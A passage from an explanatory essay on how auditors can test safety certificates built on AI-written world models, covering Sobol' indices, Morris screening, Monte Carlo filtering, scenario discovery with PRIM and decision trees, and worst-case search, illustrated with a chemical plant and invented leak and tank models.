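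As the number of assumptions grows, the corners take up a larger share of the cube. The inscribed sphere fills 31% of the cube for four assumptions and about 0.25% for ten. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) repeat the argument in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* and add that even 0.25% overstates the coverage, because tests that vary one assumption at a time lie on a cross of ten lines and leave the rest of the sphere empty.

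This shows that most combinations go untested, but not that any of them fail. In a linear model, the effects of separate changes add up, so the one-at-a-time results predict every combination. If the auditor knows which direction is worse for each assumption, a single run with every assumption at its worst value shows whether any combination within the ranges flips the verdict, as it did for the plant. But in a long model written by an AI system, an auditor may not know whether the model is linear or which directions are worse.

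Saltelli and colleagues also measured how common the practice is. They found about 6,000 journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that dealt with sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They took the 20 most cited from each of 19 fields, reasoning that other researchers copy these. Removing overlaps and unsuitable papers left 280. Of these, 34% varied one assumption at a time, 41% used a global method, and 25% were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear.

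The share of flawed papers depends on how one counts the unclear ones. In a preprint of the review, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) found 57 papers, or 20%, in which the researchers had clearly varied one assumption at a time in a nonlinear model. In another 125, it was unclear which method the researchers used or whether the model was linear. Counting those as flawed too brings the total to 65%. The abstract of the published version gives 42%. The 20% is the safest figure, because reaching 65% requires counting poor reporting as a poor method.

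A more recent review, *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026), found worse practice in one field. It covered 131 papers that put a value on the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Two thirds used one-at-a-time tests, only four used a global method, and two thirds varied no more than five inputs. None of these reviews covers safety certificates, but they give a regulator good reason to ask what a developer means by "we carried out a sensitivity analysis".

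Lack of training explains part of this. Saltelli and colleagues suspect another reason is that a global analysis may reveal a range of outcomes too wide to support any decision. A modeller may then narrow the input ranges until the output looks acceptable. Sensitivity auditing, which extends the method to the whole modelling process, is meant to detect this, among other things.

### Sobol' indices

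Global sensitivity analysis varies all the assumptions together, over their full ranges, and divides the resulting variation in the output among them. The most common way to do this uses *Sobol' indices*, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, give the standard definitions. Let Y be the model's output and X₁ to X_k its k assumptions, each with a probability distribution and all independent of one another. The first-order index of assumption i is

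S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y),

and its total index is

T_i = E[V(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / V(Y).

Here E is a mean, V is a variance, and X₋ᵢ stands for every assumption except the i-th.

S_i measures how much assumption i affects the output on its own. This effect is large if the output, averaged over everything else that varies, changes a great deal when assumption i changes. S_i is also the share of the output's variance that one would expect to remove by learning the true value of assumption i.

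T_i is the share of variance that one would expect to remain after learning every assumption except i. To calculate that remaining variance, one fixes the other assumptions, measures the variance as only assumption i changes, and averages the result over all the settings of the others. T_i includes every interaction involving assumption i, so it is at least as large as S_i. If the first-order indices add up to 1, the assumptions don't interact.

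For the plant, suppose an auditor treats every value in each range as equally likely. The formula is simple enough that the auditor can calculate the indices exactly.

| Assumption | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| r | 25% | 39% |
| b | 22% | 34% |
| p | 18% | 28% |
| L | 13% | 23% |

In the global analysis, r ranks first, ahead of b, which had by far the largest effect in the one-at-a-time tests. The order changes because most runs include enough shared failures for the operators' performance to matter. The first-order indices add up to 79%, so the other 21% of the variance comes from interactions, which those tests can't detect.

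The same runs also give an average harm rate of 5.4×10⁻⁵ per year, which is above the limit even though each of the four separate tests passed comfortably. An auditor would learn this just by varying everything together, before calculating any sensitivity indices.

These figures rest on another assumption, that all values are equally likely. Many disputes about a world model involve *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. A Sobol' index then reflects the auditor's chosen distribution as well as the plant. If the owner thinks b is almost certainly below 0.01, they will calculate a smaller index for b from the same formula.

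Sobol' indices also require independent inputs, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026). The plant may well violate this condition, since b and r could rise together. The Shapley value, an alternative from game theory, allows dependent inputs by dividing their joint effects among them, but someone still has to specify how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

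### What the indices cost, and a cheaper first pass

Most models have no formula that an auditor can integrate, so the auditor estimates the indices from runs. The usual scheme starts with two tables, A and B, each with N rows. Each row contains a random value for each of the k assumptions. For each assumption i, the auditor makes a hybrid table by copying A and replacing the column for assumption i with the one from B. The verifier then evaluates every row of every table.

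A row of A and the matching row of the hybrid differ only in assumption i, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of T_i. A row of B and the matching hybrid row share only assumption i, so S_i is larger when their outputs are more alike. A, B and the k hybrids together take N(k+2) runs.

N has to be large. Estimating the index of one input to within 10% may take 10,000 runs (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014, *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*). With N = 10,000 and ten assumptions, the scheme takes 120,000 runs, or almost 14 years on one machine if each run of the verifier lasts an hour.

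Analysts can save runs by *screening*, which means discarding the unimportant assumptions first. The best-known method, due to Max Morris, starts from a random point on a coarse grid, changes each assumption once by a fixed step, and records how much the output changes per unit of step. It repeats this from several other random points. An assumption with a large average effect (ignoring signs) matters. If its effect also varies a lot between starting points, the assumption acts nonlinearly or interacts with others.

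Morris screening takes R(k+1) runs for k assumptions and R starting points. For 100 assumptions and ten starting points, that is 1,010 runs, compared with 1,020,000 for Sobol' indices with N = 10,000. Iooss and Lemaître demonstrate Morris screening on a simple eight-input model of a river and a dyke. After 45 runs, they could set aside the river's length, width and upstream level.

Barbedienne and colleagues point out that if screening wrongly dismisses an influential parameter, that parameter stays out of every later analysis. Yu and Joseph (2026) show in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* that random starting points can also leave parts of the parameter space empty, and they propose designs that spread the same kind of tests more evenly.

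Another way to save runs is to fit an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and calculate the indices from that. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tried this on a ten-parameter model of how metals deform. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave nearly the same indices as two million runs of the model itself. For an output that changes smoothly, an emulator largely removes the need for so many model runs.

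### An assumption can explain the variance and never change the verdict

All these methods rank assumptions by how much they affect the output's variance. A regulator wants to know whether harm exceeds a limit, which can be a different question, as a small invented model shows.

Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. X₁ could stand for the ordinary variation in a plant's emissions, and X₂ and X₃ for two conditions that cause a leak only when both are extreme. Let J equal 1 if X₂ and X₃ both exceed 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The output is

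Y = X₁ + 2J,

and the plan is unsafe if Y is 2 or more.

X₁ contributes a variance of 1/12, or about 0.0833. J equals 1 with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 2J contributes a variance of 4 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.0004. X₁ therefore explains about 99.5% of the total variance, and X₂ and X₃ together explain less than 0.5%.

But X₁ has no influence on the verdict, and X₂ and X₃ cause every flip. Whatever the value of X₁, Y is at most 1 without a leak, which makes the plan safe, and at least 2 with a leak, which makes it unsafe.

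Analysts commonly use total indices to find assumptions they can fix at a convenient value, because varying them makes almost no difference to the output. The total indices of X₂ and X₃ are each about 0.47%, so an analyst would probably fix both at the baseline and focus the remaining effort on X₁. That would remove every flip in the verdict from the search space, so no later search could find one.

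An emulator wouldn't help either. There is a 90% chance that the leak never occurs in 1,000 random runs. If it doesn't, an emulator fitted to those runs would predict Y = X₁, which is correct for almost every new run.

Morris screening, by contrast, is surprisingly good at finding leaks. On a grid with levels 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the highest level lies inside the region where leaks occur. With ten starting points and 40 runs, the chance that at least one run is unsafe is about 87%, compared with 0.4% for 40 random runs. This is partly luck, since the unsafe region happens to lie in a corner. If leaks occurred only when X₂ and X₃ were both between 0.50 and 0.51, no grid point would fall there. Still, extreme values are a sensible place to look for failures, and a random sample seldom contains several of them at once.

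### Making the verdict the output

In reliability engineering, a global analysis of the raw output can be uninformative about failure, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) gives the example of a river beside a dyke. An ordinary analysis identifies which inputs influence the water level, but people behind the dyke want to know which inputs influence whether a flood occurs.

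An audit of a verdict therefore needs to replace Y with the verdict, coded as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and calculate the same indices for that. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this target sensitivity analysis. They distinguish it from conditional sensitivity analysis, which covers only cases that have already failed and measures what makes them better or worse. In the invented model, X₁ has no effect on whether a leak occurs, but it alone determines the size of Y once one has occurred.

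Changing the output reverses the ranking:

| Assumption | First-order, output Y | Total, output Y | First-order, verdict | Total, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| X₂ | 0.005% | 0.47% | 1% | 99% |
| X₃ | 0.005% | 0.47% | 1% | 99% |

The choice of index matters as much as the choice of output. Knowing X₂ alone helps little in predicting the verdict, because a leak also requires X₃ to be extreme. An auditor who calculated only first-order indices for the verdict would get 1% for both X₂ and X₃, and might conclude that nothing in the model matters much.

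The total index also has a direct meaning when the output is a verdict. The sampling scheme squares the difference between two runs that differ only in assumption i. For a verdict, the squared difference is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. If q is the share of all combinations that are unsafe, then

T_i = (probability that redrawing assumption i alone changes the verdict) / [2q(1−q)].

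So the auditor only has to count how often the verdict changes. This version of the calculation is due to Jansen, and Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) also found it among the most accurate when they compared the available formulas in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*.

Counting how often the verdict changes works only if the sample includes some changes. The invented plan is unsafe in one combination out of 10,000. An auditor would need about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one unsafe case, and many times more to estimate an index. If every run is safe, the verdict has no variance and the index is zero divided by zero. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) reports a similar problem with Shapley effects. As failure became rarer in its experiments, the estimates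 from ordinary random sampling grew more erratic, and the number of runs needed made the method hardly usable with a computationally demanding model.

Some methods reuse failures that an auditor has already found. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) extends a technique that estimates first-order indices of the verdict from unsafe runs alone. The technique compares an assumption's distribution among those runs with its overall distribution. This is efficient, but in the invented model it would recover only the two first-order indices of 1%, and another method would have to find the unsafe runs first.

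### Comparing the safe runs with the unsafe ones

*Monte Carlo filtering*, also called regional sensitivity analysis, is a simpler method that needs no indices. The auditor varies all the assumptions together, sorts the runs into safe and unsafe, and checks whether each assumption takes different values in the two groups. Raguet and Marrel trace the method to Spear and Hornberger's 1980 work on environmental models.

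Spear and Hornberger measured the difference with the Kolmogorov distance. For any value x, there is a share of unsafe runs in which the assumption is at or below x, and a corresponding share of safe runs. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares across all values of x. It is 0 if the assumption's values are distributed the same way in both groups and 1 if they don't overlap. In the invented model, X₂ is above 0.99 in every unsafe run and in only about 1% of the safe ones, so its distance is 0.99. For X₁ the distance is 0. In a real sample both figures would be approximate, and a statistical test shows whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

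We can do a small global sensitivity analysis of the plant by hand. If each of the four assumptions takes either its baseline value or the upper end of its range, there are 16 combinations, of which ten are safe and six are unsafe.

| Assumption | At its upper end in the 6 unsafe cases | At its upper end in the 10 safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| b | 5 | 3 |
| r | 5 | 3 |
| L | 4 | 4 |
| p | 4 | 4 |

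The assumptions b and r are each high in 83% of the unsafe cases and 30% of the safe ones, while L and p are each high in 67% and 40%. An auditor with limited time should therefore ask for better evidence about shared failures and the operators first. The Sobol' ranking of the harm rate also puts r and b ahead of p and L. The two analyses agree here because the plant's harm rises smoothly with every assumption and often crosses the limit. They disagreed completely in the invented model, where harm jumped in one small region.

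Filtering also works for assumptions that aren't numbers. An auditor can add a switch that selects one of the plant's three causal graphs. If b is 0.05 wherever there is a shared power supply and everything else is at the baseline, only the graph in which that supply also feeds the displays is unsafe, so that graph would account for every failure. The Kolmogorov distance requires ordered values, so comparing proportions works better for a switch.

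The main weakness of filtering is that it varies the assumptions together but examines them one at a time. Suppose that a plan for running a storage tank depends on two assumptions, the rates at which liquid flows in and out. The tank overflows if inflow is high and outflow is low, and the pump runs dry and overheats if inflow is low and outflow is high. The plan is safe when both are high or both are low. If all four combinations are equally likely, half of the runs are unsafe. But inflow is high in half of the unsafe runs and in half of the safe ones, and the same is true of outflow. Filtering would therefore suggest that neither assumption matters, and their first-order indices for the verdict would both be zero. Their total indices would both be 100%, because switching either flow between high and low always changes the verdict.

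## How does scenario discovery describe the conditions under which a plan fails?

*Scenario discovery* starts from the same safe and unsafe runs as Monte Carlo filtering, but looks for combinations of assumptions that lead to failure. In the plant's 16 combinations, filtering separately picked out b (the share of common failures) and r (the chance that the operators fail to recover). All four combinations in which both are high are unsafe, so the rule "b and r are both high" covers four of the six failures and no safe cases.

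With so few runs, anyone can find such a rule by looking through them. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed scenario discovery for models with too many runs to inspect by eye. The method grew out of a debate at RAND about what a model is useful for when nobody can test its predictions.

### Stress-testing a plan instead of agreeing on a forecast

*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) divides models into two kinds. A predictive model has passed tests against the real system, so its output is a forecast, while an exploratory model can't pass such tests, perhaps because the experiment is impossible or because small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the output. Bankes was writing for the US Army, whose analysts could not check a combat simulation against repeated world wars. A run of an exploratory model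 shows only what follows from one set of assumptions. Adding detail makes the model look more realistic but does not make it better tested.

Bankes concluded that analysts should run many alternative models and look for conclusions that hold in all the plausible ones. Since nobody can examine every plausible model, he recommended searching for critical cases that would settle a choice between policies.

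The world model behind a safety certificate is usually exploratory in this sense. Engineers can test parts of it, such as how often a shutdown channel fails, but nobody can watch the plant for 20,000 years to check the harm rate. A single admissible run is enough to refute the claim that the plan is safe in every plausible model, which no finite set of runs can prove.

A second source was *Assumption-Based Planning*, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners take a written plan and list its assumptions, including the unstated ones. They mark an assumption as *load-bearing* if the plan would fail if the assumption were wrong, and as *vulnerable* if it could plausibly turn out wrong during the plan's lifetime. For assumptions that are both, they prepare hedges and choose signposts, which are events to watch for as early signs of trouble.

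Within the plant's original ranges, changing any one of the four numbers alone cannot overturn the certificate, but changing b and r together can, so the list has to include combinations.

*Robust decision making* turned these ideas into a procedure. In conventional decision analysis, everyone must first agree on the probabilities of future conditions before the options are ranked. Lempert (2002), in *A new decision sciences for complex systems*, argued that models of complex systems often can't supply the information this requires. Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, start instead with a proposed plan, find the clusters of futures in which it does badly, and then weigh the tradeoffs of hedging against those futures. They demonstrated this by comparing near-term pollution controls meant to protect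 both economic growth and the environment through the 21st century.

This order is useful when people dispute a certificate. The plant's owner may believe that b is practically zero while a critic puts it at 15%. Both can still accept a finding that the plan is unsafe when b and r exceed certain values, and then argue only about whether those values are plausible. Policy analysts then revise the plan and test it again, but an auditor leaves that step to the developer.

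### Sampling and labelling the runs

The analysis begins with four lists: the uncertainties, the levers the decision-maker controls, the relationships connecting both to outcomes, and the measures of success. For the plant, the uncertainties are the four numbers in its table, and the lever is the AI system's plan. The formula for H gives the relationships, and the measure is whether H exceeds the limit.

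The analyst then runs the plan under many combinations of the uncertain assumptions. The usual sampling scheme is the *Latin hypercube*, which divides the range of each assumption into as many equal bands as there are runs and uses each band once. This spreads the runs evenly over each range without testing every combination. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) reports that the number of combinations can range from hundreds to millions. The analyst labels each run safe or unsafe and looks for simple regions that hold most of the unsafe ones.

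Most algorithms describe a region as a *box*, which sets a lower limit, an upper limit or both on some of the assumptions and leaves the rest free. Two numbers measure how well a box fits the failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the box contains, and *density* is the share of runs in the box that are failures.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and a box contains 80 runs, of which 60 fail. Its coverage is 60/100, or 60%, and its density is 60/80, or 75%. Failures are seven and a half times as common inside the box as in the whole sample, but 40 of the 100 failures lie outside it.

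Bryant adds a third measure, interpretability, which gets worse as the number of boxes or restricted assumptions grows. The three measures conflict because a larger box usually contains more failures but also more safe runs, and fitting the failures closely may take several boxes with many conditions each. No formula determines the right balance, so the algorithm has to offer the analyst a choice.

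### Peeling a box

The most widely used algorithm is the *patient rule induction method* (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box around all the runs. At each step it considers cutting a thin slice, typically 5% or 10% of the remaining runs, from the top or bottom of each assumption's range. It makes the cut that raises the density most and repeats this until the box reaches a minimum size.

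Later cuts can make earlier ones unnecessary. After peeling, PRIM therefore adds thin slices back at the edges of the box and keeps those that improve it, a step called *pasting*. To look for a second box, it sets aside the runs in the first and repeats the process on the rest.

The sequence of boxes forms a trade-off curve. With 10% slices, it takes about 24 cuts to get from 1,000 runs to 80. An invented sequence that passes through the box above might look like this:

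| Cuts | Runs in the box | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 9 | 387 | 95 | 95% | 25% |
| 18 | 150 | 80 | 80% | 53% |
| 24 | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| 33 | 31 | 30 | 30% | 97% |

The method is patient because each slice it removes is small. An algorithm that halved the data at each step would have only about 60 runs left after four cuts, and one bad early cut could ruin the result.

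PRIM needs an adjustment when some assumptions are categories, such as a choice between causal graphs. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, illustrate the problem with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest. One assumption has three categories and the other is continuous, so PRIM has five possible first cuts. It can drop any one of the categories or trim the continuous range at either end. If PRIM picks the cut that leaves the highest density, it drops a whole category, along with five of the 30 interesting runs. If it divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, it trims a thin slice of the continuous range instead.

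The adjusted rule also gave better coverage and density than the original in a larger test, which used 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain factors, some of them categorical. An auditor who adds a switch between the plant's three causal graphs should also use the adjusted rule, since a single cut could otherwise discard a third of the runs.

PRIM can also handle the storage tank, which fails when one flow is high and the other low, and where filtering found nothing. At first, no cut should change the density much, but in a random sample, chance makes one cut look slightly better than the others. Suppose PRIM trims the lowest inflows. High inflow is then more common than low inflow in the box, so cutting the highest outflows raises the density, and each further cut strengthens the pattern. With enough runs, PRIM should find one box for the overflow and then a second for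 the dry pump, each covering about half the failures.

### A renewable-energy target that cost too much

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated the method in 2010 on a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuels from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions this policy would be unacceptably expensive. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, an existing simulation calculated costs and greenhouse gas emissions while nine uncertain factors varied over stated ranges. Latin hypercube sampling of these factors gave 882 runs.

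EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a worked example for a software package, repeats the analysis on the original data, with small numerical differences from the published article. The policy failed in 89 runs, about 10%. The box chosen from PRIM's trade-off curve contains 87 runs, of which 67 are failures, so its coverage is 75% and its density 77%. It restricts four of the nine factors:

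| Factor | Range sampled | Limit in the box | Reappeared in resamples | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost biomass supply (million tons) | 450 to 1,000 | below 756 | 100% | 0.000005 |
| Biomass backstop price ($ per ton) | 90 to 200 | above 150 | 100% | below 0.000001 |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | above −0.42 | 100% | below 0.000001 |
| Biofuel production cost ($ per unit) | 67 to 134 | above 73 | 90% | 0.16 |

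The backstop price is what further biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out. An elasticity of −0.42 means demand falls by 0.42% when the price rises by 1%.

The last two columns give the results of checks for limits that PRIM might have set by chance. The resampling check reruns PRIM on random parts of the data and counts how often it restricts the same factors. By default, sdtoolkit, Bryant's original software for the method, does this ten times, using half of the data each time. PRIM restricted the first three factors every time and biofuel cost nine times out of ten. It restricted none of the five factors left out of the box more than twice.

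The *quasi-p-value* is the probability that chance alone would raise the density at least as much as a limit does. Without the limit on biofuel cost, the box holds 95 runs, of which 68 fail, or 72%. With it, 67 of 87 fail, or 77%. If each of 87 runs had a 72% chance of failing, 67 or more would fail about 16% of the time, so the increase may well be a coincidence. The value is called "quasi" because an ordinary p-value assumes that someone chose the limit before seeing the data, whereas PRIM chose it because it fitted the data well.

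The two checks give different results for the limit on biofuel cost, and the worked example drops it on the basis of the quasi-p-value. The simpler box has 76% coverage and 72% density. For a policymaker, it means that the target is likely to cost too much if cheap biomass is scarce, further biomass is expensive and drivers don't cut back much. This is consistent with RAND's *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions of Increasing Renewable-Energy Use*, the study that produced the simulation, which found that keeping costs down would take significant progress in renewable technology and biomass production.

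The box leaves out 21 of the 89 failures. They are scattered among 787 other runs, and PRIM found no second box that met the threshold. A description of three quarters of the failures may be enough for a policymaker, but a safety auditor should list the other 21 alongside the box, because any of them could be a witness if its assumptions are admissible.

### Boxes or decision trees?

The main alternative to PRIM is a *decision tree*, usually built with an algorithm called CART (classification and regression trees). CART splits the runs in two at the threshold that best separates safe runs from unsafe ones, then splits each part again. It needs less judgement from the analyst than PRIM does because it divides the whole assumption space automatically.

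On the renewable-energy data, EMA Workbench reports a tree with eight regions. The best region covers 61% of the failures with a density of 64%, and both figures are lower than those for PRIM's box. The tree also never splits on the supply of cheap biomass, one of the three conditions in PRIM's box, so someone who saw only the tree would have had no reason to ask about biomass.

ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, compared the methods at Delft University of Technology on artificial problems with a known answer. They scattered 10,000 points over a square and marked those inside a certain shape as failures. To imitate the blurred boundaries of real models, they also marked some points just outside it. One shape was a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, and the other was a barbell, two discs joined by a bar. They included HHCART(D),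 a type of decision tree that can make slanted cuts.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rotated rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rotated rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. But the figures alone don't settle it. HHCART(D) beats PRIM slightly on both measures for the rectangle, and elsewhere each method gains on one measure what it loses on the other. PRIM wins because its descriptions are simpler and because the analyst can choose from a whole curve of boxes. HHCART(D) described the barbell as a single region, but needed four inequalities that each mixed both inputs. Its slanted cuts also failed to find the four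 straight lines that would have enclosed the rectangle.

Two flat shapes are weak evidence for world models with hundreds of assumptions, and the researchers picked PRIM's boxes by hand. Earlier comparisons found no method clearly better than the others, and Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen suggested using several together. That seems the better advice for an audit, because the verifier's runs take most of the compute and trying a second algorithm on the same runs adds very little.

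### What a box adds to an audit

With L and p at their baselines and b and r varying over their original ranges, the plant's plan is unsafe in about 22% of combinations. Two boxes show the choice an auditor would have:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| b at least 0.065 and r at least 0.34 | 56% | 100% |
| b at least 0.05 and r at least 0.25 | 95% | 76% |

Either description is more useful to a regulator than a list of several hundred unsafe runs. The second means that the danger lies mostly where at least 5% of channel failures have a shared cause and the operators fail at least 25% of the time. It also suggests what evidence to collect. If drills showed that the operators fail no more than 23% of the time, no value of b up to 0.1 would overturn the certificate, as long as L and p stay at their baselines. After approval, the same limits can serve as signposts. If maintenance records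 began to show that more than 5% of channel failures had a shared cause, the regulator would have a reason to reopen the case.

Someone still has to choose the box, and the choice affects how serious the problem looks. An auditor sympathetic to the owner could publish the first box and describe the danger as confined to a small region, although 44% of the failures lie outside it. A critic could publish a box so large that most runs in it are safe. The auditor should therefore publish the whole trade-off curve. Nor should the auditor automatically prefer a simpler box. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) found in two behavioural experiments that users of such scenarios preferred greater accuracy.

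A density of 76% means that 76% of the sampled combinations in the box fail, not that the plan has a 76% chance of failing under those conditions. The figure therefore depends on the ranges that the auditor sampled. Field data support values of b up to 0.2. If the auditor extends the range that far and keeps the same lower limits on b and r, the density of the second box rises to 92% and its coverage falls to 79%, even though the plant is unchanged.

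A box can also include inadmissible combinations, because it allows any pairing of values within its limits. If the admissibility rule excludes some pairs, the auditor has to leave them out of the sample and check that the box doesn't include them. A box can't replace a witness, which is a specific unsafe run that a reviewer can repeat. About a quarter of the second box is safe, so the owner could dispute the box by pointing to a safe combination inside it, but couldn't dispute a witness that way.

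The conflict between coverage and density in this example comes from the shape of the unsafe region. Its edge is a curve, because the rarer shared failures are, the more often the operators can fail before the plan becomes unsafe. At b = 0.05 the plan becomes unsafe when r passes 0.42, and at b = 0.1 when it passes 0.23. A box with sides parallel to the axes must leave out part of this region or include safe combinations, however many runs the auditor does.

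One remedy is to rotate the data before running PRIM, so that the sides of the box can slant. ter Horst and colleagues note that this makes the result harder to interpret, works poorly with categorical variables and applies the same rotation everywhere. For the plant, a better remedy is to treat the product of b and r as a single assumption, which is the share of channel failures that have a common cause and that the operators fail to recover from. The plan becomes unsafe when this share passes roughly 2.2%, and this limit follows the curve closely. But an auditor would think of using the product only after seeing the formula or a plot of the failures, and spotting such a combination is much harder in a long model written by an AI system.

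Rare failures are a bigger problem, because PRIM can describe only failures that are already in the sample. In the invented leak model, 1,000 random runs would usually contain none. Even when a sample contains a few failures, the minimum box size can prevent PRIM from isolating them. ter Horst and colleagues didn't let a box shrink below 5% of the runs. With that setting and ten failures in 1,000 runs, every box would contain at least 50 runs, so none could have a density above 20%, even if all ten failures had the same cause. An auditor can lower the minimum, but a box around ten runs is more likely to reflect chance. Taking a larger sample helps if the verifier is fast, and an optimiser can search for the worst case directly instead of relying on random runs to include a failure.

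## How can a search be aimed at overturning the verdict?

Scenario discovery looks for patterns in runs that the auditor chose in advance. An optimiser uses the result of each run to select the assumptions to try next.

The auditor must first choose what the optimiser should look for. One option is the *worst admissible case*, the admissible combination of assumptions with the highest harm. Another is the *nearest flip*, the witness that changes the fewest baseline assumptions. The number it changes is the *flip distance*. A flip distance of one means that changing a single assumption overturns the certificate.

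### Breaking a model on purpose

Earthquake engineers already search for worst cases. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes Drenick's method of critical excitation, which measures a structure's safety against the worst earthquake up to a given magnitude, since no building would pass if the magnitude were unlimited.

Simulations of whole economies or ecosystems have many more inputs than earthquake simulations do. Sharp (1976), in *Sensitivity Analysis Methods for System Dynamics Models*, showed that hill climbing can measure the effects of large parameter changes in such simulations. Hill climbing repeatedly takes small steps in whichever direction raises a score.

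Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, used an automatic search to challenge the conclusions of World3, the simulation behind the 1970s study *The Limits to Growth*. World3 links population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution. Most of its published scenarios end in a sharp decline of human welfare during this century, according to Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*. Each small part of the model is easy to follow; for example, the stock of non-renewable resources can never rise. But according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, nobody can understand all the interactions at a glance.

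Miller used a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidate combinations, runs the model on each, and discards the low-scoring ones. It makes new candidates by mixing the values of two good ones and adding small random changes, then repeats the process. The search found small but powerful nonlinear effects in World3, which Miller took as possible signs of weakness in the model.

The chemical plant example shows why mixing candidates helps when assumptions interact. One candidate might change only b, the share of common failures, from the baseline to 0.1. Another might change only r, the chance that the operators fail to recover, to 0.5. Their harm rates are 43% and 20% of the limit, respectively. A new candidate that takes b from the first and r from the second reaches 216%.

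Miller wanted to find flaws in a model so that people could improve it. In a safety audit, a flaw in the world model and a real danger can both appear as a combination of assumptions that pushes harm over the limit, so the auditor has to find out which it is. Even if a flaw caused the verdict to flip, the owner can't simply dismiss the result, because the certificate relies on the same model.

Later work applied the technique to engineered systems. Mills, Filliben and Haines, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, investigated genetic algorithms that steer a population of simulators towards performance loss or collapse. They wanted to give engineers a tool for finding improbable but costly failures in a design.

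### Holding the policy fixed

The Exploratory Modeling Workbench, an open-source Python library, includes a ready-made version of the worst-case search. Kwakkel (2017), in *The Exploratory Modeling Workbench*, describes a model as a function

M = f(X, L),

where X stands for the uncertainties, L for the levers and M for the outcomes. Analysts usually fix X at a reference scenario and search over L for a good policy. In *worst-case discovery* they fix L and search over X for bad outcomes. An audit has the same arrangement, with the certified plan as L and the assumptions as X.

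EMA Workbench's *Directed search* demonstrates this on a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. Five uncertain factors, including how quickly the lake cleans itself, vary over stated ranges. The model has four outcomes, including peak pollution and economic benefit. To find the worst case, the analyst reverses the desired direction of every outcome, so the optimiser maximises pollution and minimises benefit.

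After 1,090 runs, the optimiser returned eight bad scenarios. Peak pollution and economic benefit traded off against each other, so no single scenario was worst for both. A safety specification with several limits can have the same problem. An auditor can avoid it by running a separate search for each limit, because breaking any one limit makes the plan unsafe.

The search can vary the form of the model as well as the numbers in it. Kwakkel suggests turning a disputed relationship inside the model into a categorical variable, like the switch between the plant's three causal graphs. An optimiser could then vary the graph along with b and r. *Towards Machine Wald* discusses a method that goes further, optimal uncertainty quantification, which optimises over admissible functions and probability distributions together.

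Searching for the worst case doesn't always produce an alarming result. In *A scenario discovery study of the impact of uncertainties*, Halim, Kwakkel and Tavasszy (2016) applied both scenario discovery and worst-case discovery to the port of Rotterdam and found the port's competitive position quite robust overall.

### A search loop for the worst admissible case

The optimiser needs a score that shows how close each candidate comes to a flip. A natural choice is the *harm margin*, H(π, a)/h − 1, which is positive when the plan is unsafe. At the plant's baseline the margin is −0.96. The score also needs a penalty for leaving the admissible space:

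score(a) = H(π, a)/h − 1 − λv(a).

Here v(a) measures how far a is from satisfying the admissibility rule, and is zero if a satisfies it. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. EMA Workbench handles constraints similarly, with a function that returns the distance from feasibility.

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Fix the plan π, the limit h and the admissibility rule.
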